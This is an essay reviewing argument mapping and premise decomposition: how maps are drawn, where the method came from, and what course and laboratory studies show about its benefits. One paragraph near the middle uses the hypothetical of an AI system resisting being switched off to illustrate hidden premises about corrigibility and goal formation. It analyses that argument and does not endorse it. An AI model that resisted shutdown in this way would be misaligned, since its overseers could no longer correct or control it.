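# Argument Mapping and Premise Decomposition as Aids to Judging Arguments

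## What is an argument map, and how is one made?

An argument map is a diagram of a piece of reasoning. Its boxes contain claims, and its links show which claims are offered as reasons for or against others. (A mind map looks similar but links ideas that people associate, whether or not one is a reason for the other.) Teachers use argument maps in critical thinking courses, and a few legal scholars have used them to sort the evidence in trials. Premise decomposition means rewriting an argument as a list of separate premises and the conclusion they are meant to support, with or without a diagram. Both methods produce a reconstruction, which is an explicit version of the argument in the text. Most of the difficulty lies in identifying the premises that the author left unstated.

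### From a letter to a map

Suppose a local newspaper prints this letter:

> The town library should open on Sundays. People who work from Monday to Saturday can't get there on any other day. And think of the teenagers! Opening on Sundays would give them somewhere quiet to revise, which they need, because most of them share a bedroom.

The mapper starts with the conclusion, which the mapping literature often calls the contention. Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, in *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, advise students to number the claims in a passage and then ask what the point is. Here the point is the first claim, that the library should open on Sundays, and it goes in the top box. The mapper leaves out the line about thinking of the teenagers because it is a command, which is neither true nor false. Every other claim goes in its own box as a full sentence. Words such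 as "because" and "so" stay out of the boxes, since the links already show how the claims are related. Those words are useful but not infallible clues to the structure. Davies and colleagues give the example of someone who says that Sally was hungry earlier, "so that is why you can see her eating a sandwich now". The speaker is explaining why Sally is eating a sandwich rather than arguing that she is, since the listener can already see it.

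Four claims are left to place under the contention. One of them, that most teenagers share a bedroom, bears on the library only indirectly, as a reason to think that teenagers need a quiet place to revise. It therefore goes one level further down, beneath the claim it supports.

The other three could be separate reasons, or some of them could work together. To find out, a mapper can remove one claim and check whether the rest still support the contention. Without the claim about people who work from Monday to Saturday, the point about teenagers is unaffected, so the workers are an independent reason. But if opening on Sundays would not give teenagers a quiet place, perhaps because of noise next door, their need for quiet is no reason to open. These two claims are co-premises, which support the conclusion only together, so the support fails if either is false. "It would give teenagers somewhere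 quiet" seems to carry some weight alone, but only because readers supply the need for quiet without noticing. ReasoningLab's *Tutorial 2*, part of a course written for mapping software, says that the idea of claims working together is among the hardest it teaches. The distinction matters because an objection that defeats one co-premise defeats the whole reason but leaves any independent reasons intact.

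### Two rules for finding hidden premises

A hidden premise is a claim that an argument needs but the text does not state. The same tutorial's Golden Rule is that every simple argument has at least two co-premises. The reason about people who work from Monday to Saturday contains only one claim, so by that rule it is incomplete. Two further rules help a reader find the missing premises.

The Rabbit Rule is that every significant term in the conclusion must appear in one of the premises. It is named after the idea that nobody can pull a rabbit out of an empty hat. In the library argument, the stated premise, tidied up, is that people who work from Monday to Saturday can use the library only if it opens on Sundays. This premise contains "the library" and "opens on Sundays" but not "should". It states a fact about who can use the library and when, while the conclusion is about what the library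 ought to do. The argument therefore needs a premise with "should" in it, and a natural candidate is that the library should do whatever it takes to let everyone in town use it.

The Holding Hands Rule covers the remaining terms. It requires every significant term in a premise to appear in the conclusion or in another premise. So far, "people who work from Monday to Saturday" appears in only one premise, and "everyone in town" appears only in the premise just added. The missing premise that connects them is that some people in town work from Monday to Saturday. This is very likely true, but in a town of pensioners it would be false, and the reason would no longer support the conclusion.

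Often the first rule is enough to expose a weak argument. Workshop slides from the University of Melbourne (2023) use the argument that schools should ban uniforms because uniforms are expensive. "Ban" has to come from somewhere, and the premise that supplies it is that we should ban expensive things, which hardly anyone believes once it is on the page. In other cases the two rules point to the same sentence. Davies and colleagues take a remark about Jackson Pollock's painting *Blue Poles*: only art that represents the world can hold a wide public down the generations, so *Blue Poles* will not hold one. The painting's name appears in the conclusion and in no premise, and "represents the world" appears in one premise and nowhere else. Put together, they give the hidden premise that *Blue Poles* does not represent the world. (A strict mapper would tie in "art" as well, by adding that the painting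 is art.)

The rules determine which words the missing premise should contain, but not its exact wording. Someone could complete the library argument with the milder claim that the library should let in as many people as it can afford to. That claim is easier to believe and probably closer to what the letter-writer meant, but it doesn't guarantee the conclusion, because the library might not be able to afford to open on Sundays. The mapper has to choose between a premise that guarantees the conclusion and one that the author would accept, and two people mapping the same text may well choose differently.

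ReasoningLab points out that satisfying the rules doesn't make an argument good. A rule sheet, Critical Thinking Skills BV's *Argument Mapping* (2013), gives an example that satisfies both: Fred constantly eats fish, anyone who constantly eats fish likes fish, therefore Fred likes fish. Every term appears in two of the three statements, but the second premise may be false, since Fred may eat fish because it is cheap rather than because he likes it.

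### Attaching objections

*Objection and Replies*, a set of teaching notes from Northern Arizona University, says the only two ways to object to an argument are to claim that a premise is false or that the conclusion does not follow from the premises. Whether the conclusion is true hardly matters for this purpose.

An objection to a premise is easy to place. For example, the objection that the library stays open until nine on Thursdays goes under the premise that people with daytime jobs can't use it unless it opens on Sundays. An objection to the step from the premises to the conclusion is harder to place. Suppose someone replies to the newspaper, "By that logic the library would have to open at three in the morning for people on night shifts." This person doesn't dispute what the original letter says about who works when, but objects that those facts don't support the letter's conclusion.

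ReasoningLab's *Tutorial 5* teaches students to expect this second kind, the inference objection, more often than the first. To map one, students fill in the argument's hidden premises and find the one the objection targets. The night-shift reply, for example, targets the premise that the library should do whatever it takes to let everyone in. Austhink's *Rationale Exercises* (2007) give a more obvious example, the argument that John enjoys smoking, so you should smoke. You can accept that John enjoys smoking and still reject the assumption that links his enjoyment to what you should do. The same exercises tell students to show only the co-premises that improve or clarify the map. This sensibly relaxes the Golden Rule, because complete maps quickly fill up with claims that nobody would dispute.

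The finished map of the letter, with the two objections added, looks like this in plain text:

```
The library should open on Sundays.
|
+-- REASON
|     People who work from Monday to Saturday can use the
|     library only if it opens on Sundays.
|       +-- OBJECTION: It stays open until nine on Thursdays.
|     (hidden) Some people in town work from Monday to Saturday.
|     (hidden) The library should do whatever it takes to let
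|     everyone in town use it.
|       +-- OBJECTION: It need not open all night for people
|           on night shifts.
|
+-- REASON
      Opening on Sundays would give teenagers a quiet place
      to revise.
      Teenagers need a quiet place to revise.
        +-- REASON: Most teenagers in town share a bedroom.
      (hidden) The library should give teenagers what they need.
```

The Rabbit Rule produced the last hidden premise too, since "should" was missing from the second reason just as it was from the first.

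### The same argument as a list

Philosophers more often write reconstructions as numbered lists. The first reason becomes:

1. People who work from Monday to Saturday can use the library only if it opens on Sundays.
2. Some people in town work from Monday to Saturday. (Hidden)
3. The library should do whatever it takes to let everyone in town use it. (Hidden)
4. Therefore, the library should open on Sundays.

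An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. One can check this by trying to imagine the first three lines true and the fourth false. That is impossible here, because if some townspeople can get in only on a Sunday, and the library should do whatever it takes to let everybody in, then it should open on Sundays. The version in the newspaper had only the first line as a premise, and that line could be true and the conclusion false, so the letter-writer's argument was not valid until somebody added the other two lines.

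A valid argument can still have false premises. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true, and this one is probably unsound. The Thursday evenings are evidence against the first line, and the third, read literally, would require the library to open all night. Adding hidden premises until an argument is valid turns a hard-to-see doubt about the step from premises to conclusion into doubt about a specific sentence, which a reader can accept or reject.

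An unsound argument may still have a true conclusion. Nothing in this list affects the teenagers' need for quiet, which may be reason enough to open.

### Where the method came from

Richard Whately, a logician who became Archbishop of Dublin, described most of the procedure in *Elements of Logic*, first published in 1826. He told students to begin with the last point an author establishes, find the ground on which it rests, and then treat each premise as a new conclusion and repeat, until they reach claims that need no proof. A footnote in the 1831 edition suggests drawing the result "in the form of a Tree". Van Gelder (2009), in *Earliest argument map*, reports that people in the field generally regard the book's diagram as the first argument map. He suspects that an earlier one exists but has never found one, and he notes that Whately's diagram is only a template, with letters where the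 claims would go. Whately's own worked example, an analysis of a book defending the Christian miracles, is in prose with numbered headings. He left one premise out of most of its steps, remarking that the learner would "be able easily to supply" it. Later teachers of the subject were less confident that learners could do this.

The American jurist John Henry Wigmore charted the evidence in legal cases from 1913 onwards. *Argument diagramming in logic, law and artificial intelligence* reproduces part of his chart about a suspected poisoning. A man in apparent health died within three hours of drinking whiskey. Perhaps he died of colic, from which he had often suffered, but witnesses saw leg cramps and clenched teeth, which colic would not produce. The chart thus contains an objection and an answer to it. Goodwin (2000) thinks Wigmore's charts are worth reviving because they represent the strength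 of an argument by how it meets objections. Few lawyers adopted them. Logic textbooks came to diagrams separately, beginning with Monroe Beardsley's in 1950, which used numbered circles for statements and arrows for the steps between them. A reader could question a statement in Beardsley's diagrams but not a step. In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin added a separate element, the warrant, to justify the step. For example, when we conclude that a man born in Bermuda is presumably British, the warrant is the general rule, based on a law, that permits the conclusion. A warrant works much like a hidden co-premise, except that Toulmin expected it to have exceptions.

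Drawing maps by hand was tedious, and mapping remained a minor classroom exercise until software arrived. In the late 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder and his colleagues at the University of Melbourne built Reason!Able, and later its successor, Rationale. Users could type whole claims into the boxes and move them around, instead of using numbers and a separate key as in earlier diagrams. The tutorials for Rationale teach the Rabbit and Holding Hands rules.

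### Why mapping might help

The most common explanation of why maps help is about memory. Davies (2014), in *Computer-Aided Argument Mapping as a Tool for Teaching Critical Thinking*, says that people can attend to only a few points of a debate at a time and tend to pick those that favour what they already think. Tim van Gelder (2007), in *Rationale why does it work complementation*, compares the problem to playing tic-tac-toe without pen and paper. Most people find it hard to keep track of the moves even in that trivial game, and a serious dispute has many more parts. A map stores those parts outside the head, and colour and position make them quick to retrieve. Rationale colours reasons green and objections red, so a practised user can see that one claim opposes another before reading either, whereas a reader of prose has to work it out from the wording.

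A second explanation is that maps are stricter than prose but easier to use than formal logic. Van Gelder argues in *Rationale why does it work semi formality* (2007) that ordinary prose is too loose for hard arguments, and that making people translate everyday disputes into logical symbols is so impractical as to amount to "sophistical sadism". A map requires only full sentences, a single contention, explicit links and stated assumptions. Van Gelder conjectures that there is a "sweet spot" between prose and logic, and concedes that Rationale may have missed it by being too formal or not formal enough.

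Maps also help expose gaps in reasoning. Davies and colleagues observe that the faults of a badly made map are easy to see, while dense prose can seem more rigorous than its reasoning is. A newspaper reader can go from the premise about people who work on Saturdays to the conclusion about Sunday opening without noticing a gap. Someone who has to put the two claims in boxes, and who knows the Rabbit Rule, will notice that "should" appears in the conclusion but not in the premise.

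These are conjectures, mostly from people who design the software or teach with it. Eight years after his first proposals, van Gelder (2015) acknowledged in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* that there had been little research on why mapping works. He added another possible explanation, that practice with maps gives people mental templates for the structure of arguments, which they can then use anywhere.

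The conjectures lead to different predictions about who should benefit. If maps mainly help memory, a reader should gain from seeing someone else's finished map. If the help comes from finding gaps, the reader has to make the map while judging the argument, because whoever drew a finished map has already filled the gaps, rightly or wrongly. If practice builds templates, a person who has trained with maps should judge arguments better even without one. Showing readers a map, having them make one and training them with maps are different interventions, and success with one is weak evidence for the others. Training takes a course, often a semester long. Making a map takes skill as well as time, and according to van Gelder, philosophers can find even a short text surprisingly difficult to map.

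### How to tell whether it helps

Researchers usually report the benefit as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose scores on a reasoning test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and people who used maps average 58 while people who did not average 50. Then *d* is (58 − 50) / 10, or 0.8. Dividing by the standard deviation makes it possible to compare results from tests with different scales. Davies estimates that a gain of 0.8 takes an average student from the 50th percentile to roughly the 79th. By a widely used rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

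The meaning of *d* depends on which two averages the researchers compare. If they compare the same students before and after a course, *d* includes whatever those students would have gained anyway from a semester at university. If they compare two groups that were not randomly assigned, the study is a quasi-experiment, and the groups may have differed from the start.

A single score can also hide which kind of mistake people make. They can miss a flaw by accepting a flawed argument, or raise a false alarm by faulting a good one. If ten of twenty arguments are flawed, a reader who accepts them all misses ten flaws and a reader who rejects them all raises ten false alarms, but both score ten out of twenty. This is a particular concern with mapping. If every argument has at least two co-premises, and authors seldom state them all, a diligent mapper will find something unstated in almost any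 text and may mistake a harmless omission (such as that some people in town work on Saturdays) for a defect. A study that counts only the flaws people find can't show whether their judgment improved or they just became more suspicious.

Both errors are especially serious when nobody can look up the right answer. People who judge conceptual alignment arguments are in this position, because these are verbal arguments about making AI systems safe that neither experiment nor formal proof can currently settle. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith regards conceptual research of this kind as especially hard to evaluate. Many of the arguments look simple. One, in its shortest form, is that switching an AI system off would stop it from reaching its goal, so the system will resist any attempt to switch it off. "Resist" appears in the conclusion but not in the premise, so by the Rabbit Rule something is missing,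 presumably the claim that the system will resist anything that would stop it from reaching its goal. That claim concerns corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to let people correct it, change its goals or shut it down. The stated premise also assumes that the system has a goal that switching it off would frustrate. Whether it has one depends on goal formation, the process by which training gives an AI system whatever goals it ends up with. A reader can doubt either claim and accept the other, which is hard to see while the argument is a single sentence.

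## Do courses in argument mapping make people better at analysing arguments?

Students who take a demanding course in argument mapping usually improve their scores on reasoning tests by more than a semester at university would normally explain. The maps' contribution to this improvement is much less certain, because the courses with the biggest gains also gave students unusual amounts of practice and feedback. Students generally take the test at the end of the course without a map, so these results are evidence about the effects of training.

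### The Melbourne courses

The best-known results come from the University of Melbourne, where van Gelder's team built a critical thinking course around Reason!Able. Students spent most of the semester mapping arguments on a computer, starting with easy passages and working up to hard ones. The course did not cover symbolic logic or probability. Students took the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, a standard multiple-choice test, at the beginning and end of the course. To encourage them to try, the teachers made 5% of the course mark depend on the better of the two scores. Van Gelder reports that scores rose by about 20%, an effect size of 0.87, but the study had no control group.

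Philosophers at nearby Monash University were sceptical and accepted a challenge to compare the two universities' gains on the California test. The Monash students started slightly ahead, but the Melbourne students improved far more. Van Gelder himself might have been the reason, since he had designed the course and the software and had been the only lecturer. To test this, the two sides replaced him with an inexperienced outsider, Twardy, who describes the result in *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* (2004). Twardy lectured to about 135 students and thought he had taught the first half of the course poorly. They still gained 0.72, about 90% of the 0.8 that van Gelder's students usually gained. The method evidently works without van Gelder as the lecturer, although he still led two of the nine discussion groups and the materials were his.

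Marking maps takes a lot of skilled time, and Monash later tried to automate it. *Improving critical thinking using web based argument mapping exercises with automated feedback* (Butchart, Forster and colleagues, 2009) describes software in which students highlighted part of a passage, labelled it as a conclusion, premise or co-premise, and immediately saw a green tick or a red cross. Students spent the first half hour of each weekly tutorial on these exercises and gained 0.45 over the semester, roughly half the Melbourne figure. Their task was easier than mapping from scratch, because the software showed how many parts of the argument were left to find, and when a premise was unstated, students picked it from a multiple-choice list instead of working out what was missing.

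### Setting the gains beside other courses

A study without a control group can't show whether students gained more than they would have without the course. Van Gelder tried to answer this question by pooling studies. By 2015 he had found 26 that tested students before and after a one-semester mapping course. He averaged their gains, giving larger studies more weight, and compared the result with averages from other researchers' reviews. The table shows his figures alongside those for the two individual courses.

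| Course | Gain (*d*) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive mapping courses (15 studies) | 0.85 | van Gelder |
| Melbourne course with a new lecturer | 0.72 | Twardy |
| All mapping courses (26 studies) | 0.7 | van Gelder |
| Monash course with automated feedback | 0.45 | Butchart and colleagues |
| Critical thinking teaching in general | 0.34 | van Gelder |
| One semester at college | 0.11 | van Gelder |

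In the intensive courses, mapping was the main activity, students had plenty of homework, and the teachers were good at mapping. After subtracting the 0.11 gain attributed to ordinary college life, van Gelder credits mapping courses in general with a gain of about 0.6. He ranks intensive mapping among the most effective known ways to improve critical thinking at university. Students in mapping courses also gained about twice as much as those in critical thinking courses in general. A similar claim has reached teachers through Surovell (2023), who tells philosophers in *An Accessible and User-Friendly Argument Mapping App* that mapping is "about twice as effective" as other methods.

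These comparisons are not fair, because the students in the different studies differed in more than how they were taught. Twardy admits that the classes in his comparison differed in material, lecturer, size, ability and motivation, among other things. The 0.34 is an average over courses of every quality, while the 0.85 comes from courses whose teachers were skilled and probably keen. A good course of another kind might do much better than the average. Students in a McMaster University course that did not use the Melbourne method gained about 0.5, slightly more than the Monash students gained with their automated maps. Van Gelder concedes that some other form of teaching might be as good as mapping.

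The benchmarks may also measure something different. A before-and-after gain includes ordinary progress over the semester and practice from having already taken the test, and a control group removes most of both. Van Gelder does not say how many of the 117 studies behind the 0.34 had control groups. If many of them did, the 0.34 should be compared with 0.6 rather than 0.7. Researchers also disagree about how much students gain in a semester of college. Twardy's sources put the gain over the whole first year at 0.34, which would be about 0.17 per semester, while a large American study that van Gelder cites found only 0.18 over two years.

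Effect sizes are also hard to compare between classes, because they depend on how much students' scores vary. If two classes both improve by 3 points, the effect size is 0.75 in a class with a standard deviation of 4 points, but only 0.5 in a class with a standard deviation of 6. Students at selective universities tend to have similar scores, so effect sizes there can look inflated. Melbourne is selective, but this explains little of its result, because Twardy notes that using the standard deviation from the test's manual changed the effect sizes by no more than 0.07. Van Gelder reports no such check for the 26 pooled studies. Many of those studies are also unpublished. Including them guards against counting only the successes, but makes the average hard for others to verify.

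### Courses with a comparison group

Carnegie Mellon University allowed a fairer comparison because it taught introductory philosophy in several parallel sections. In two semesters of 2004, 103 students took sections that taught argument diagrams, and 166 took sections that taught more traditional analysis, in which students paraphrased arguments and listed their premises. The diagram sections had two lectures on the technique and then weekly homework, much of it with pencil and paper. All 269 students took an exam at the start and end of their semester. For each of several short arguments, they had to identify the conclusion and premises, say how the premises fitted together and judge whether the argument was good.

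In both semesters, the students who learned diagrams improved by 22 percentage points and the others by 18. The difference was statistically significant after adjustment for starting scores, but small, at about 0.3 standard deviations of the students' gains in the first semester and 0.2 in the second. Students chose their own sections, and no lecturer taught both ways, so the lecturers may account for some of the difference. The type of representation students used in the final exam also predicted how much they had gained, so part of the benefit may have come from drawing diagrams during the exam rather than from having trained with them.

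Princeton ran a much more intensive course, a twelve-week seminar for first-year students described in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018). The seminar ran seven times between 2013 and 2017, with fifteen students each time. In class, students worked in groups of two or three to map passages from philosophers such as Judith Jarvis Thomson and David Lewis, while three instructors went round helping. The instructors rarely explained the readings, because they wanted students to work out the arguments for themselves. For homework the students mapped more passages, at first by filling in the blanks in ready-made maps and after four weeks from scratch. They received comments on their drafts, then written comments on the revised maps they handed in. The instructors designed the course to provide at least ten hours of practice a week, including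 class time.

The comparison group was 56 other first-year students at Princeton. The researchers could not assign students at random, so they focused on recruiting people who had been interested in the seminar but had not got a place. This deals with the most obvious objection, that students who want to study arguments differ from those who don't. The students who got places may still have differed from those who missed out.

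Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, at the start of the semester and again 85 days later. These questions typically give a short argument and ask what it assumes, what would weaken it or where it goes wrong. The test has two equivalent forms, and half of the students took them in the opposite order, in case one was easier. The 105 seminar students got 2.6 more questions right the second time. The controls got about 0.5 more, which could easily be chance. Cullen and colleagues calculate an effect size of 0.71 from this difference (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). They compare the seminar students' improvement to the gap between the median student at a top-10 law school and at a top-30 one.

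The 0.71 makes the advantage look larger than some other reasonable calculations would. It is the difference of 2.1 questions divided by the standard deviation of the students' *improvements*, which is about 3 questions. Their scores on the first test had a larger standard deviation, 4.1, and dividing by that gives about 0.5. The controls had also started 1.5 questions ahead, and students with low first scores tended to improve more, since some low scores are due to bad luck that is unlikely to recur. When the researchers adjusted for this, the seminar's advantage fell to 1.5 questions, or a little under 0.4 of the standard deviation on the first test, which is still a respectable gain on a test of general reasoning.

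Effort is another possible explanation. Most of the controls were paid $20 to take the tests, while the seminar students had, by the second test, spent a semester with instructors they might have wanted to please. Van Gelder warns that motivation can greatly affect scores. Cullen and colleagues found no meaningful difference between paid and unpaid controls, but only ten were unpaid, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

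The Princeton researchers also compared essays from the seminar with essays from a large introductory lecture course that had the same readings and essay topics for part of the semester. A grader who didn't know who had written each essay or what the study was about marked all 15 seminar essays and a random sample of 44 from the lecture course. On a nine-point scale, the seminar students averaged higher for understanding the arguments (7.5 against 5.8), presenting them accurately (6.9 against 5.5) and structure (6.7 against 5.3). The overall effect size was 0.87, but the confidence interval is wide (0.26 to 1.48) because there were so few seminar essays. Nobody collected essays at the start of the semester, so the seminar students may already have been better at writing them.

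Writing an essay is closer than answering multiple-choice questions to what a person does when judging a real argument, and the understanding scores are the best sign that the seminar taught something useful. But they can't show that the maps were responsible, because the controls had no training in analysing arguments. At Carnegie Mellon, where both groups had such training, the advantage of diagrams was much smaller, but the students also did less mapping.

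### How good are the tests?

The size of the benefit depends heavily on the test. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2013 report co-written by Neil Thomason, who devised the Rabbit and Holding Hands rules. It covers studies in which students took both the California test and LSAT questions, and the effects were a third as large on the LSAT questions.

Nobody knows exactly why, but the California test has several weaknesses. According to the research that Cullen and colleagues cite, its questions do not consistently measure one ability, and its two forms are not equivalent. The forms also share some questions, either unchanged or trivially altered, so a student who takes both will see some questions twice. LSAT logical reasoning questions are more consistent with one another, and people's scores stay fairly stable when they retake the test.

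Most of the earlier research on mapping used the California test. If the gap applied everywhere, van Gelder's pooled estimate of 0.7 would fall to 0.2–0.3 on the LSAT. It probably doesn't, since the Princeton seminar students gained 0.77 on LSAT questions over their course. But the gap is still a reason to distrust any ranking of teaching methods that depends on the California test alone.

Twardy defends the test because its questions look nothing like the course exercises. In a typical question, students read that Susan and Andrew eat out whenever Mark is late for dinner, and have to work out what must be true. Students who improve at this after a semester of mapping passages have presumably learned something general. Twardy adds that in years when Melbourne students also wrote essays or took another standard test, those results favoured the mapping course too.

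Even the better tests don't measure whether students wrongly find fault with good arguments. LSAT questions often present an argument as flawed and ask what the flaw is. The Carnegie Mellon exam did ask whether each argument was good or bad, but the markers gave credit for the right kind of reason (one about whether the premises were true or supported the conclusion), whether or not the verdict was right. A student who had learned to find fault with everything could have done well on either test.

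### The rest of the research

Most other studies are small. *Charting the field* (2025), a review of research on argument visualization in higher education, found 45 studies in a February 2024 search. Of these, 34 were quasi-experiments and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. With 25 students in each of two groups, the margin of error on an effect size is more than half a standard deviation either way, which makes it hard to distinguish a large benefit from a negligible one.

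Many of the 45 studies also taught very little mapping. In 18, the researchers only showed students how the software worked, and in another 16 they gave no training or did not mention any. The remaining 11 taught students about types of argument. Nine studies measured success by the maps students produced, which is a fair test of whether they had learned to draw maps but is no evidence that they had become better at judging arguments in prose.

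The review classed the studies as quasi-experiments, qualitative studies, mixed-method studies or case studies, except for two with no stated design. It had no category for randomised trials. In 2015 van Gelder wrote that nobody had run a large trial that randomly assigned students to a course with maps or a similar course without them. He put this down to practical obstacles. A university would have to run two versions of a course, override students' choices between them, and match the versions in content and in how much they motivated students.

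*The Effects of Argument Visualization Tools on Higher Education Learning Outcomes* (Lin, Chang, Lin and Ryoo, *Technology, Knowledge and Learning*, May 2026) is the most recent meta-analysis and combines 14 studies. Fairleigh Dickinson University, where Ryoo teaches, announced that the tools significantly improved critical thinking and academic writing, but did not say by how much (FDU, 2026). The benefits were largest for multilingual students and those learning English as a foreign language. They were also larger when teachers combined the tools with focused, carefully supported instruction than when teachers used the tools throughout a course.

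This last finding seems to conflict with van Gelder's. In his pooled studies, the students who did the most mapping gained the most, and he suggests that an even more demanding course might produce gains of between one and two standard deviations. Both findings could be true, because a teacher can use mapping software all semester without giving students much practice, and a short course can be intensive. The outcomes also differ, since planning an essay in a second language takes different skills from finding the flaw in someone else's argument. And with only 14 studies, it is hard to tell the effect of short, focused teaching from that of other features those courses shared. The finding casts doubt on the idea that longer courses are always better, but it does not yet justify choosing short ones to train people to judge arguments.

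Clearing House Unterricht (2023), a Munich service that summarises education research for teachers, describes a 2014 meta-analysis by Wecker and Fischer of computer programs that support students learning in groups. The programs had a small average effect, 0.39, on students' skill at argumentation and none on their knowledge of the subject. This is weak evidence about maps, because group work with a supporting program is not much like the Melbourne course.

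### Maps or practice?

In a post about attempts to replicate the Melbourne courses, van Gelder responds to people who have tried mapping and got disappointing results. He says that the method has two ingredients, lots of practice and mapping software, and that practice matters more. Practice is labour-intensive because somebody has to set the exercises and comment on the answers, so other universities tend to keep the maps and cut the practice. He predicts that they will get weaker results as long as they do this.

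The reply is plausible and fits the figures. The Monash students, with half an hour a week, gained about half as much as van Gelder's. Harrell's *Teaching Argument Analysis and Representation with an Online Course* provides more direct evidence. It compared two versions of the same online course in argument diagrams and found that students gained significantly more from the version with more numerous and varied exercises. Both versions taught diagrams, so the diagrams cannot explain the difference.

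But the reply also weakens the case for maps. If most of the improvement comes from practice, a course with lots of practice and no maps might do nearly as well. Comparing the Melbourne students with students who did little practice of any sort can't rule that out. The reply also makes the method hard to refute, since its defenders can always tell a critic that more practice was needed. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance how much practice is enough.

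In other subjects, good teaching can produce large gains without maps. Twardy cites a survey of 62 introductory physics courses, in which students gained 2.18 standard deviations with interactive teaching and 0.88 with traditional teaching. Those students were learning physics as well as a skill, so their gains are not comparable with gains in critical thinking. Still, such a large difference from teaching style alone suggests that the Princeton seminar's three instructors and weekly rounds of comments deserve some of the credit for its results. Cullen, who taught the seminar, seems to agree. Interviewed in Noden's *Mapping an Argument* (2016), he compared working with arguments to learning the guitar, where people improve with practice and the right feedback.

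Maps may still be useful because they make feedback easier to give. Twardy found that even bright students kept drawing co-premises as if they were independent reasons. A teacher might never notice that mistake in an essay, but it is obvious on a map. When a map broke the Rabbit Rule, Twardy could just write "RR" beside it, and students could quickly find the problem themselves. Van Gelder similarly claims that an hour of practice with maps is more useful than an hour with prose. If so, maps and feedback work together, and an estimate that excludes the effect of feedback would miss part of the maps' benefit. A better study would compare two courses with the same hours and the same number of teachers, one using maps and the other using prose.

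Few studies come close to that. *An evaluation of argument mapping as a method of enhancing critical thinking* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2012) compared an eight-week online mapping course with no teaching, using 74 psychology students. This comparison tests the whole course, including the practice. *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* describes a better-designed trial, which divided 81 students between training in mapping, training in writing hierarchical outlines, and a control group. Writing an outline also makes students sort an argument into levels, so the difference between the first two groups is a reasonable estimate of what the diagram adds. But with only about 27 students in each group, the margin of error is roughly half a standard deviation either way, which is more than the whole advantage of diagrams at Carnegie Mellon.

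Cullen and colleagues call separating the effect of the maps from that of the rest of the course a critical priority, and in 2018 they were already running laboratory experiments to do it. One group learns to analyse arguments from diagrams and the other from matching prose, so both get the same sort of instruction. Each group then answers questions about new texts, using diagrams or prose descriptions as it did in training. This deals with the problem of unequal practice, but the people who trained with diagrams also have one in front of them during the test. If they do better, the reason could be their training or that a finished map makes an argument easier to follow.

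## Does seeing an argument as a map improve the judgment of it?

People who see an argument as a diagram rate it differently from people who read it as prose, and they remember more of it immediately afterwards. Whether they judge it more accurately is an open question, because researchers have measured other outcomes instead. Cullen and colleagues announced a laboratory comparison of prose and diagrams in 2018, but they do not seem to have published the results. Those results might have helped, but they would have answered a narrower question. The study's multiple-choice questions asked people to identify the logical structure of short texts, and a reader can do that correctly without noticing that a premise is false.

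### Rating arguments with and without a graph

The largest reported differences come from Belgrade. Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022), in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, tested 98 master's students in special education who knew nothing about argumentation theory. They randomly assigned 57 to see arguments as text with a graph, and 41 to see the text alone. (The headings of the paper's results tables swap these numbers, but the percentages show which way round is right. The text-only group scored 48.8% on one item, which is 20 people out of 41, and no whole number of people out of 57 gives that figure.)

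The graphs were simpler than the map of the library letter. Each argument was shown as a single letter of the alphabet, and an arrow meant that one argument attacked another. The graphs had no links for support and no separate premises. All the students began with a short tutorial on arguments and attacks, then answered three practice questions by choosing the graph that matched a text. They got about three-quarters of these right. In each of the 16 tasks that followed, they read two to four short arguments and rated each one from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong).

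The researchers checked the ratings against principles that computer scientists have proposed for ranking arguments in graphs of this kind. The table shows how often each group followed these principles, and the effect size of the difference.

| Principle | What it requires | Text only | Text and graph | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Adding unrelated arguments doesn't change the ranking of the original ones | 73.1% | 88.8% | 0.81 |
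| Anonymity within a task | Arguments in matching positions in a graph get equal ratings | 71.5% | 91.4% | 1.19 |
| Anonymity between tasks | Graphs of the same shape get the same ranking, whatever the arguments are about | 24.9% | 63.5% | 1.37 |
| Void precedence | An argument that nothing attacks ranks above every argument under attack | 47.3% | 73.0% | 0.88 |
| Maximality | An argument that nothing attacks gets the top rating | 38.8% | 57.2% | 0.70 |

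The graph group complied more often on all 44 items, and the difference was statistically significant on 27. On one item, which required equal ratings for three arguments, 82.5% of the graph group complied, compared with 24.4% of the text-only group. The students were assigned to groups at random, so differences between them are an unlikely explanation, and the graphs did change how people rated the arguments.

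### Why following a principle is not the same as being right

One task is about tennis. John thinks that a match should end when a player has won three sets, and Pierre thinks two sets should be enough. Gerhard claims that players will be exhausted by the end of the season if every tournament requires three sets to win a match. Ichiro says that the players' association should give young players more money, because sponsors have too much influence.

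In the graph, John's and Pierre's arguments attack each other, Gerhard's attacks John's, and Ichiro's is not connected to the others. Nothing attacks Gerhard's argument or Ichiro's, so both should rank above the other two under void precedence. With the graph, 68.4% of students ranked them that way, compared with 41.5% without it.

But a careful reader could reasonably rate Ichiro's argument as weak, and would then break the principle. It is not obvious why the influence of sponsors is a reason to pay young players more. The hidden premise may be that young players depend on sponsors for their income and have to do what the sponsors want, and this may be false. The argument is unopposed in the graph only because the other three speakers are talking about something else. Vesic and colleagues similarly suspect that maximality is too strong. Only 21.1% of the graph group gave both Gerhard and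 Ichiro the top rating.

Some formal theories give a different answer from void precedence. The graphs come from Phan Minh Dung's 1995 theory, which determines which arguments a reader can accept together. Only John's argument attacks Pierre's, and Gerhard's argument defeats John's. Under Dung's theory, Gerhard's argument therefore defends Pierre's, and a reader should accept both, along with Ichiro's. A student who rated those three arguments as equally strong could cite Dung's theory in support, but the experiment would count the answer as wrong.

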